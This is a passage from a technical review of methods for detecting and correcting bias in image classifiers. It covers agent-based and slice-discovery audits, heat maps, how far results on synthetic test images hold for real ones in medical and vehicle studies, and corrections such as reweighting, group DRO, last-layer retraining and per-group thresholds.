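A language model proposes ideas that fit the text it was trained on. Text often connects aprons with women and kitchens, so an agent that investigates an apron detector will probably test those early. It is less likely to test for an arbitrary pattern in the detector's training data, such as the yellow squares that Salman and colleagues added to dog photographs. SAIA's instructions partly make up for this by listing kinds of bias to consider, including lighting, camera angle and spurious features, but the list also steers the search toward the kinds it names.

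The tools can reinforce the same expectations. When asked for a person wearing a tie, SAIA's image generator almost always drew a man. If a tie detector relies on seeing a man, it will give nearly all of these pictures high scores, and the results won't show that gender matters. Li and colleagues tested this by controlling how often the generator drew men. SAIA always found the bias eventually, but it took more rounds when the generator drew men more often.

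The wording of SAIA's hypotheses was also more varied than that of the true descriptions of the 130 models. This suggests that the agent doesn't just keep repeating one idea, although a varied set of guesses can still leave out the right one. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and much stronger models now exist. A stronger model would probably design better experiments, but it would still draw its first guesses from what people have written.

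### Why planted biases are easier to find

Most of the success rates above are for biases that researchers planted, which are usually easier to find than natural ones.

Planted biases nearly always involve attributes that have names. Eyuboglu and colleagues chose subgroups from existing dataset labels, and a vision-language model can recognise most of the attributes in SAIA's test models from a short phrase. A natural bias may involve a texture or a camera angle that no common phrase describes.

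Planted biases are also strong. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a trained model only if it was at least 10 points less accurate on the subgroup than elsewhere. SAIA did worse when Li and colleagues weakened the planted dependency and changed nothing else about the test.

Finally, tests often plant only one bias in a classifier. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that methods do better when a classifier has one planted weakness than when it has several, so such tests may misrepresent how methods perform in practice. In a natural classifier, many weaknesses overlap, and one photograph may be dark, blurred and taken from an odd angle. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang (2025) criticizes most slice discovery benchmarks for labeling whole images and using simplified correlations like those in Waterbirds and CelebA. These benchmarks can't show whether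 a method would find, for example, that a detector misses pedestrians who are partly behind parked cars.

Tests that plant a known weakness in a classifier can also understate a method's ability. A classifier trained on real images has natural weaknesses besides the planted one, and a method that reports one of those gets no credit. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers whose other errors were random, which makes the scoring fairer but the task less realistic.

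### Choosing between the methods

| | Data needed | Access needed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice discovery and Bias-to-Text | Correctly labelled images, with enough mistakes to group | The classifier's outputs; Spotlight also needs its final hidden layer | Failures on kinds of image absent from the labelled set, and features that the embeddings or captions don't capture |
| Classifier-to-Bias | A description of the task, and a search engine or large image collection | The classifier's outputs | Attributes that the language model doesn't propose or the search can't find, and small gaps |
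| SAIA | The name of a label, and some photographs to start from | The classifier's scores | Ideas that the language model doesn't try, scenes that the generator draws badly, and one of two alternative causes |

A team that has labelled images should start with slice discovery, because those images include ones the classifier actually gets wrong. An agent is better for following up a suspicion, since it can change one thing and check whether the score moves. It is worth running both because they miss different biases. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security, and that teams still need ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled images.

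### Heat maps as an audit tool

A more familiar way to look for an unexpected bias is to use heat maps, or feature attributions, which colour each pixel of an image by its estimated effect on the classifier's score. In a well-known early example, a heat map showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heat maps would reveal such a shortcut to someone who didn't know about it. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They kept the classifiers that relied heavily on the addition and, for comparison, normal ones that did not.

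Heat maps highlighted the tag when the auditor supplied an image that contained it, but they often did so for the normal classifiers as well. The table shows how closely four kinds of heat map resembled one that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Kind of heat map | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
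|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the simplest kind of heat map highlighted the tag slightly more when the classifier ignored the tag than when it relied on it, so an auditor would have learned almost nothing from seeing a bright tag. None of the heat maps reliably revealed a dependence on background blur, which has no distinct object to highlight.

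Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. A control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The other groups also saw heat maps, scores for named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. Among people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not make them reject the classifier. When the researchers told people what to look for, only those who saw the concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

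Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks that relied on an added square, stripe or noise pattern and 100 that did not, then trained another classifier to distinguish the two kinds using only their explanations. On pictures of simple shapes, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when the explanations were heat maps and 80% to 89% when they were influential training images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

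This shows that the information exists, but an auditor would struggle to use it. The classifier that analyzed the explanations was trained on dozens of networks with the same known shortcut, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have such a set of networks.

More recent work acts on the network's internal representations instead of producing images for a person to inspect. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks these representations into concepts and identifies those likely to be spurious, without using bias labels. Suppressing those concepts substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because it shows that suppressing the concepts changes the classifier's errors. But the method needs access to the classifier's internals, and the main biases in both datasets were already well known.

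## Whether results on generated images hold for real ones

When a classifier mislabels a generated picture, either the classifier or the picture may be at fault. Faulty pictures can make a sound classifier look biased, which wastes some of the team's time. They can also hide a real bias, so that the team releases a biased classifier to the public.

### Pictures that don't show what the auditor asked for

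An image generated from the prompt "an orange minivan in snow" may contain no minivan. If a classifier correctly labels that image as something else, the test still counts an error. Suppose 10% of the images contain no minivan, and the classifier never labels those as minivans. If it mislabels 2% of the actual minivans, the measured error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%, a false alarm caused by the images without minivans.

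The generator may also draw the minivan but leave out the snow. Suppose the classifier fails on 30% of orange minivans in snow and 2% of other minivans, and 40% of the generated pictures lack snow. The measured failure rate is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 2% = 18.8%, which is more than a third below the actual rate of 30%.

Metzen and colleagues, who built the PromptAttack search, call these pictures "out-of-class" and "out-of-subgroup". When they asked for cars of a given colour, type and background, CLIP matched about 89% of the pictures to the right combination. Giving the object's name 1.5 times its normal weight in the prompt made the search more accurate, but a higher weight damaged the images. Newer versions of Stable Diffusion did worse than an older one at recovering planted errors, so a team that upgrades its generator needs to repeat its checks.

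### Edits that change too much

The make-up edits by Denton and colleagues sometimes changed the hair too, so a higher smile score could be due to the hair rather than the make-up. The change in hair can also hide a bias. If make-up raises the score by 0.05 and the new hair lowers it by 0.05, the test shows no effect and misses both biases.

To separate the two effects, Denton and colleagues proposed having people look at each pair of faces and report any difference in hair. The auditor would then average their answers in the same way as the changes in score. The researchers left that study for later and relied on their own inspection of the images.

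Newer image editors also change more than the intended attribute. The diffusion method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* removes make-up when it edits CelebA's "male" attribute, but it keeps long hair, because CelebA includes long-haired men. Shukla found that edits to a smile, eye colour or hair often altered the clothing, background or lighting. When Jung and colleagues edited people's apparent sex, they did not reject a picture just because the make-up had also changed. A classifier that reacts to make-up could therefore seem to react to sex.

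*Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) tries to break such links. Its method learned from about 20,000 CelebA faces in which sex and hair colour were strongly associated, and it generates faces of one sex with hair colours in the same proportions as the whole population. It reduced the mismatch with those proportions by 40% to 50%, so at least half remained. The method also needs a label for the feature it corrects, so it can't correct a link that nobody has noticed.

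### Traces that people can't see

Even a generated image with the right content differs from a photograph in ways that affect a neural network. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a dataset that recreates 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A network could tell the copies from the originals with very high confidence. The researchers then trained a classifier on copies with correct labels and originals with wrong ones. It did poorly on real photographs, and no test that used only generated images could have revealed this. Nobody would build such a classifier by accident, but it shows that a perfect score on generated images doesn't guarantee good performance on real ones.

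Ordinary classifiers usually do much better. *GenSyn10* (2026) took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on images from three generators, and the best classifier was 96.86% accurate. That figure is an average over ten common categories at 32 by 32 pixels, so it is weak evidence about rare subgroups.

In an audit for bias, these traces matter most when they affect groups unequally. If they add 3 percentage points to every group's error rate, the gaps between groups stay the same. Generators also tend to make scenes look more polished. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) compared 1,712 pairs of photographs and generated counterparts, and found that the generated versions had cleaner low-light areas, better framing and less of a documentary look. A generator that lights everyone well would hide a classifier's failures on underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people,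 like the failures NIST found in face recognition.

### Generators with biases of their own

Text-to-image diffusion models under-represent marginalised groups and can exaggerate social biases, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The survey describes changing the prompt as by far the most common remedy. An auditor who asks for "a female lawyer" will get enough women, but if they all have the same age and hairstyle, the test may miss failures on other women. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) lists lost variety, distorted textures and shapes, and distorted fine detail as three likely reasons why generated images make poor training data.

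The amount of bias also depends on the generator's settings. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used a vision-language model to classify each person's gender. With more denoising steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. The share of men kept rising long after image quality stopped improving.

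Roos and colleagues trained some generators themselves, so they could compare the output with the training data. The amount of bias depended on the number of steps and on guidance, the setting that controls how closely the generator follows the prompt. The pictures were more biased than the training data with strong guidance, but could be less biased with weak guidance. The researchers think strong guidance pulls pictures towards the average for the prompt. For an auditor generating pictures of minivans, stronger guidance should mean fewer pictures without a minivan but also fewer unusual minivans.

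Roos and colleagues warn against using the word "amplification" without a baseline. They did not measure the share of male lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, so their lawyer result shows only that the settings change the bias. They also cite Seshadri and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent amplification of gender stereotypes came from comparing detailed training captions with short test prompts.

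### Checking the pictures

The simplest check is to have people inspect the generated images. McDuff and colleagues had five people label the gender of each of 400 generated faces, 50 for each combination of race and gender, and rate its quality from 0 to 5. For seven faces (1.75%), most raters saw a different gender from the one requested. The average quality was 3.39, with no significant difference between groups.

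If all seven wrong faces were meant to be men, then 3.5% of the male faces looked female. The generator's mistakes could then explain most of SightEngine's 5.14% error rate in classifying men's gender, but much less of the 15.8% rate for IBM's service. The main findings concern race, but the raters did not label it, so they did not confirm that faces generated as Black or Northeast Asian looked that way.

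Human raters can't detect traces of the generator that only a network responds to. Testing a second classifier can help show whether the images are at fault. For example, ConvNeXt-B recognised nearly all the generated minivans, while VGG16 often got them wrong. Faulty images were therefore an unlikely cause, though the generator's traces might still confuse VGG16 more easily. If both classifiers had failed, the cause would have been unclear, because the images could be wrong or the classifiers could share a bias.

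Control images from the same generator can help rule out such traces as the cause of a bias. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) studies classifiers built from diffusion models, which are biased towards an object's typical attributes, such as its usual colour. The researchers generated fruit in unnatural colours with the same procedure as their other test images, and the bias disappeared, although it should have remained if traces of the generator had caused it. The bias also appeared on a set of real images.

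The strongest check is to test the classifier on real photographs that match the generated images. Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for small orange minivans seen from behind in snowy forests. They filtered the results by hand and kept 16. The classifiers they tested labelled between six and eight of these "snowplow", so the failure also occurs on real photographs.

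The error rate on generated images was a poor estimate of the rate on real ones. ConvNeXt-B failed on 1% of the generated minivans and on 6 of the 16 real ones. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 16 runs from 18% to 61%, so chance can't explain the difference. The search may have picked unusually difficult photographs, and a comparison with real photographs of ordinary minivans would show how much of the error rate is specific to this subgroup. The gap between models also shrank on real images. VGG16 failed about 25 times as often as ConvNeXt-B on generated images, but it failed on 8 of the 16 real ones, only two more than ConvNeXt-B.

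### A synthetic test set of chest scans

Sixteen photographs can confirm one failure, but an audit may need error rates for dozens of groups. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a synthetic test set could provide those rates. Their classifier detects COVID-19 in chest CT scans, which are made up of many cross-sectional images called slices. They divided patients into ten subgroups by sex and age.

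They used a real test set of 71,037 slices from 746 patients as the reference. They compared it with a smaller real set of 16,761 slices from 187 patients, meant to resemble what a hospital might have, and with synthetic sets that matched the reference in size and patient mix. They generated the synthetic slices with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they trained on CT scans with prompts that gave the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. They averaged the results over five training runs of the classifier and five synthetic sets.

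Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP, TN, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. An MCC of 1 means that every answer is right, 0 means that the classifier does no better than guessing, and −1 means that every answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier finds 80 of 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 45 of 900 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 93.5%, but its MCC is only 0.68, because more than a third of the patients it flags are healthy.

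The synthetic sets ranked the subgroups by MCC in the same order as the large real set, with a rank correlation of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.00). The small real set's rank correlation with the large one was 0.61 (0.29 to 0.68). Results for recall, the share of sick patients found, were similar, at 1.00 for the synthetic sets and 0.68 for the small real set.

The next table shows the average error in a subgroup's MCC, compared with the large real set.

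| Slices from the subgroup in the small real set | Error of the synthetic sets | Error of the small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend using synthetic images to decide which subgroups need attention and real images, wherever enough exist, to measure the gap. They warn that the cut-off of 1,500 applies only to their generator.

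### How far to trust the chest-scan result

The perfect ranking is unlikely to be luck, since seven subgroups can be ordered in 5,040 ways. But the study could rank only seven of its ten subgroups, possibly because MCC is undefined for a subgroup that has only sick or only healthy patients. Auditors most need help with such sparse subgroups. On a third measure, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall, the rank correlation of the synthetic sets was only 0.43.

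The synthetic scans also may not have shown the right ages. A separate classifier identified the requested age band in only 33% to 37% of them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five bands. It identified the requested sex in 84% to 85%. The age classifier may have been poor, since age is hard to judge from one slice. If it was accurate, most of the scans requested for women over 80 resembled those of younger people.

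If the synthetic sets copied each subgroup's share of sick patients, they would reproduce some of the ranking even if the images showed the wrong ages or patients looked the same in every subgroup, because MCC depends on how common the disease is. A classifier that is right about 98% of sick patients and 98% of healthy ones has an MCC of 0.96 if half the patients are sick, but 0.83 if only 5% are. This can't be the whole explanation, because recall doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

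A more serious problem is that the generator was trained on most of the reference data. The researchers trained it on 62,829 slices, then pooled these with 24,969 others and split the pool into the large and small real sets. About 72% of the pool was therefore training data, and the synthetic scans may partly reproduce the patients whose results they were meant to predict. The comparison also favours the synthetic sets, because the generator was trained on scans from 644 patients and the small real set contains only 187. A hospital with labelled scans from 644 patients could use them as test images, so the approach makes more sense for a hospital that can download a generator trained elsewhere.

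The small real set has about 90 slices per patient, so the cut-off of 1,500 slices represents only about 17 people. Some subgroups had fewer than 200 slices, perhaps from two or three patients. Unsurprisingly, a test on so few people was unreliable. But sample size does not explain why the synthetic sets' own error was more than twice as large in the subgroups with more real data.

The decision threshold also affected the comparison. At a threshold of 0.5, overall MCC was 0.047 lower on synthetic scans than on real ones. At 0.24, which the researchers chose using real validation scans, the difference was 0.026. Choosing the threshold on the synthetic scans reduced the difference to 0.017, but Ibrahim and colleagues advise against this because it hides the mismatch.

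### A cleaner test on chest X-rays

Another study by the same team, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), did not train the generators on the 28,174 real X-rays in its reference set. It measured AUROC in 27 groups defined by age, sex and race. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

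The pattern was similar. In the nine rarest groups, the average error was 0.023 with synthetic images from the team's generator, CompDiff, and 0.074 with a real test set with 6 to 47 images per group. In the nine most common groups, the average error was 0.038 with synthetic images and 0.010 with real ones. For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the reference AUROC was 0.783. The synthetic images gave 0.777, while 51 real images gave 0.878, with a confidence interval that excluded the reference value.

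This is better evidence than the CT study because the reference patients were new to the generator, though it still covers only one classifier. It would also be useful to compare the estimates from generated images with a baseline that uses the classifier's overall AUROC for every rare group. A generator that ignored age, sex and race would give roughly the same estimates as this baseline, and it could look accurate if the groups hardly differed.

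The estimated share of sick patients whom the classifier labelled healthy depended heavily on which generator made the images. The estimate differed from the real value by 9.7 percentage points with CompDiff, 23.5 with RoentGen-v2 and 28.4 with FairDiffusion.

The realism of a generator's images did not predict how small its error would be. Two radiologists who did not know the source of each image rated FairDiffusion's images 4.13 out of 5 for realism, almost the same as CompDiff's at 4.17 and well above RoentGen-v2's at 2.36, but FairDiffusion had the largest error. The comparison is indirect because the radiologists rated images from separately trained versions of the generators, but it suggests that an expert's approval of generated images is not enough to show that results on them hold for real ones.

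### Synthetic melanomas

In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) tested three public skin-cancer classifiers on 81,600 synthetic melanoma images they had generated, 850 for each of 96 combinations of sex, age and Fitzpatrick skin type. They also ran the classifiers on real melanomas from the MILK10K collection, so the synthetic results can be checked against real ones. Each gap in the table is a difference in the share of melanomas found, in percentage points.

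| Classifier | Sex gap, synthetic | Sex gap, real | Skin-type gap, synthetic | Skin-type gap, real | Worst skin type, synthetic | Worst skin type, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 1.1 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 17.3 | IV | I |
| MelaNet | 1.2 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 34.0 | IV | V |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 9.9 | 15.7 | 13.1 | 14.8 | IV | I |

The sex gap had the same direction on synthetic and real images for all three classifiers. DeepGuide and MelaNet found more melanomas in men, and SkinLesionDensenet found more in women. But the gap was smaller on the synthetic images, by a factor of more than seven for MelaNet. A team that relied on synthetic images and allowed a gap of up to five points would have passed two classifiers that exceeded that limit on real images.

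All three classifiers did worst on skin type IV in the synthetic images, but none did in the real ones. The synthetic skin did not get steadily darker from type I to type VI, though Watanabe and colleagues point out that skin in the real images doesn't either, because lighting and cameras vary. The results on real images are also uncertain. The detection rates for type I in those images are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were only about 16 melanomas on type I skin.

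Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the synthetic and real images show similar patterns and that synthetic images can serve as a fairness test. Their figures support this for the direction of the sex gap but not for skin type. They also call MelaNet the fairest of the three on skin type, although it has the widest gap in both sets of images.

Poor performance on the synthetic images can also hide a gap between groups. DeepGuide found only about 5% of the synthetic melanomas, compared with roughly 20% of the real ones, and a detection rate that low leaves little room for groups to differ. The researchers sensibly recommend checking that a classifier works reasonably well on the synthetic images before comparing groups.

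### What a finding supports

A failure on generated images shows only that one classifier, at one threshold, mislabels pictures made by one generator with particular settings. If people have confirmed that the pictures show the right thing, the failure is a good reason to look for real photographs of the subgroup. It does not give an error rate for the public or show which of two classifiers is safer. A test without failures gives even less assurance, because the generated pictures may lack snow or variety, or have flattering light, and any of these can hide a bias.

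Confirming a large failure takes few photographs. If generated images suggest an error rate of 30% in a subgroup and 2% elsewhere, the sample-size formula for comparing two groups calls for about 23 real images from each group. Finding no errors in 23 photographs of the subgroup would rule out a rate of 30%, but the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Confirming a small gap takes hundreds or thousands of real images, and using a generator doesn't remove that requirement.

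Once real photographs confirm a failure, the team can report it as a fact about the classifier, with an error rate and confidence interval calculated from those photographs. The team can then use the generated images to investigate the cause, by varying features that real photographs seldom separate, such as the colour of a minivan and the snow around it. If the team can't find or take suitable photographs, it should record the failure as unconfirmed and keep it in the audit's results.

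## Correcting the classifier and testing it again

The right correction for a bias depends on its cause. Giving a group's photographs more weight in training will not help if the cropping code cuts off people's heads. The table pairs each cause described earlier with a first correction to try.

| Cause | First correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Too few images of a group | Collect more of them | Access to the group, and correct labels |
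| Spurious correlation | Collect images that break the link, rebalance the training, or retrain the last layer | Group labels for at least some images |
| Wrong labels in one group | Relabel that group's images | A better source for the correct answer |
| Bias in pretrained weights | Fine-tune every weight on images where the feature doesn't predict the label | Enough new training images |
| Cropping or resizing | Change the preprocessing code | A quick check on images of each shape |
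| An unsuitable threshold | Move the threshold | Labelled images on which to choose it |
| New cameras or patients | Collect images from the new setting | Continuing access to that setting |

A correction based on the wrong diagnosis can make a classifier worse. For example, several methods give extra weight to images that the classifier gets wrong. If those images are mislabeled, the classifier learns the annotators' mistakes more thoroughly.

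### Collecting the missing images

New photographs add information that rearranging the old ones cannot, but they need to show the group that the classifier gets wrong. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for 32 of CelebA's labels, using either 10,000 or 160,000 images. With the larger set, average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.4%, but accuracy on the worst of four groups, defined by sex and the label, fell slightly from 62.2% to 61.7%. A larger sample from the same collection usually has the same links between sex and label, so training on it encourages a classifier to rely on them just as much.

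Zietlow and colleagues recommend collecting images in rounds. The team tests the classifier on held-out images, gathers more examples from the group on which it does worst, then retrains and tests again. This can be slow, because a hospital may wait years for a few hundred new cases of a rare disease in a small group. Builders therefore also look for ways to make better use of the images they have.

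### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training image by a weight, usually *n*/*n_g*, where *n* is the number of training images and *n_g* is the number in that image's group. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land each get a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86. The 3,498 landbirds on land each get about 1.4, so one waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 of them.

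Resampling changes how often each image is used in training. Upsampling draws images from small groups more often. Subsetting discards images until all groups are the same size, which for Waterbirds would leave only 224 of the 4,795 images.

Reweighting alone often achieves little with a large network. Once the network has memorised every training image, the loss on each is almost zero, even when multiplied by 86. Builders therefore combine reweighting with a strong penalty on large parameters, or stop training early. With these measures, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about two points on each.

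### Minimising the worst group's loss

A group's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to classify. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to how badly each group is doing. It looks for the network weights θ that solve

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group *g*. Sagawa and colleagues' version gives each group a weight *q_g* and repeats three steps:

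1. Take a training image from group *g* and calculate its loss, ℓ.
2. Multiply *q_g* by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescale the group weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce ℓ, with a step proportional to *q_g*.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, η is 0.1, and the losses are 2.0 for group B and 0.2 for group A. After one image from each, group B's weight is about 0.545 and group A's is about 0.455. Group B's weight keeps growing as long as its loss stays higher than group A's.

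This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, a few points above reweighting, and added less than 5% to the training time. But it needs strong limits on memorisation. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training. The team needs a group label for every training image, but the finished classifier doesn't need group labels for new images.

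### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a method that needs less computation. The builder first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then assembles a small set with equal numbers of images from every group, preferably images the network has not seen. Finally, the builder retrains only the last layer on this balanced set. The idea is that an ordinary network learns to recognise both the bird and the background, but its last layer relies too heavily on the background.

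*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* compares this method with three others, including its own technique of suppressing concepts that look spurious. The last two columns show worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Images that need group labels | What the builder retrains | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing suspect concepts | None | Nothing | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | Whole network | 86.7% | 81.1% |
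| Group DRO | Training and validation images | Whole network | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images | Last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Just Train Twice trains one network, then a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. The concept method used a smaller network on Waterbirds than the other methods did, so its figure there isn't directly comparable with theirs. It started from 45.9% and 43.4%, so it helps, but much less than methods that use group labels.

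*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* varied the balance of both the original training images and the images used to retrain the last layer. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the retraining images were better balanced than the original ones, although some researchers had reported that it helps even without a balanced set. The size of the smallest group therefore limits the method. If that group has eight images, a balanced set of four groups has only 32.

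Retraining only the last layer also fails if the network has discarded the useful information before that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, used features from every layer instead and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A related problem appeared in Salman and colleagues' work with yellow squares, where retraining only the last layer left the inherited bias in place.

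### How the corrections do in newer tests

Most of these figures come from two benchmarks whose biases were known in advance, and newer comparisons are less encouraging. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 alternatives to ordinary training on up to seven datasets, including Waterbirds and images of faces and skin lesions. They tuned every method separately for each dataset, including ordinary training, which many earlier studies had tuned poorly. Most of the alternatives did not reliably outperform ordinary training.

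The table shows how often five of the methods made the classifier better or worse for both groups in a dataset, compared with ordinary training.

| Method | Both groups better, validation images | Both groups better, test images | Both groups worse, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| FSCL | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
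| Resampling | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Group DRO | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

RandAugment applies random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the training images. It needs no group labels and was not designed to reduce bias. FSCL trains the network to produce similar representations for images with the same label, whichever group they come from.

Tan and colleagues recommend trying augmentation first, which is sensible because it helped on every dataset and takes little effort. But by their figures, it widened the performance gap between the groups on five of the seven datasets, because the group that already had better results gained more. They also found that the choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights affected fairness more than the network's depth did, so a team should tune these before it tries a specialised method.

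Last-layer retraining did very well on Waterbirds in the same study. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness there but not on datasets with social groups, so Tan and colleagues warn against judging a fairness method by its results on Waterbirds.

Corrections are also harder to tune when data is scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used sets of only 800 training and 200 validation images. The smallest groups each had eight training images and two validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is nearly useless for choosing between settings.

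In their comparison, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistently effective method. It shares its name with Jung and colleagues' method but works differently. It edits each training image until the classifier changes its answer, then asks an expert whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. This adds images to the groups that lack them, without needing group labels. However, Bender helped develop the method, and experiments can use an unbiased classifier in place of the human expert, so other researchers still need to confirm the result with real experts.

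### Changing the threshold after training

Moving a threshold requires no retraining. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016 that builders choose a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates. Their weaker standard, equal opportunity, requires the same true positive rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *b*),

where Ŷ is the classifier's decision, *Y* is the correct answer and *A* is the group. Equalised odds, the stricter standard, also requires equal false positive rates. To find a threshold that misses 5% of a group's sick patients, the team takes labelled images of, say, 200 such patients and sets the threshold between the tenth and eleventh lowest scores.

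In this invented example, a classifier misses 5% of sick patients in group A and 15% in group B, and wrongly flags 4% of healthy patients in both. Lowering group B's threshold cuts its misses to 5% but raises its false alarms to 11%. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients in group B, of whom 100 are sick.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 15 | 5 |
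| Healthy patients flagged | 36 | 99 |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 70% | 49% |

Ten more sick patients get a diagnosis, and 63 more healthy ones get a false alarm. Healthy members of group B are harmed most, through worry and further tests. The hospital pays for those tests, and patients from both groups may wait longer if appointments are scarce. This may be a good trade if the disease is deadly and the next test is a harmless scan, but a poor one if the next test is a risky biopsy. For a content filter, a lower threshold would mean removing more innocent pictures of people in the group.

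The new thresholds satisfy equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because healthy people in group B now get false alarms almost three times as often as those in group A. If the classifier can't separate sick from healthy patients in group B any better, the only way to equalise both error rates is to deliberately make worse decisions for group A. Hardt and colleagues' method can do this by making some decisions at random.

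Separate thresholds also require each person's group as an input whenever the software runs. A hospital may have this in its records, but a content filter usually has only a picture. Guessing the group from the picture adds another classifier with its own biases, and anyone it misclassifies gets the wrong threshold.

The law may also prevent a team from using separate thresholds, so the team should take legal advice first. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on race and health. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids the need for group data, but it increases false alarms in group A as well.

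### Training on synthetic images

A generator can supply training images for a group with few real ones. In their chest CT study, Ibrahim and colleagues generated 40,000 slices, with 2,000 for each combination of sex, age band and diagnosis. They tried training on the real and synthetic slices together, and training on the synthetic slices first and then fine-tuning on real ones at a tenth of the learning rate. The table shows the results on real scans, using the MCC score described earlier.

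| Training data | Average MCC | MCC in the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A class-balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, pooled | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, pooled | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real ones | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The third and fifth rows use almost the same data, but training in two stages more than tripled the score in the worst subgroup. Ibrahim and colleagues think that when synthetic and real slices are pooled at 80 to 1, the real ones can't correct the generator's errors. In two-stage training, the classifier sees only real slices in the second stage. Pooling worked better with more real data.

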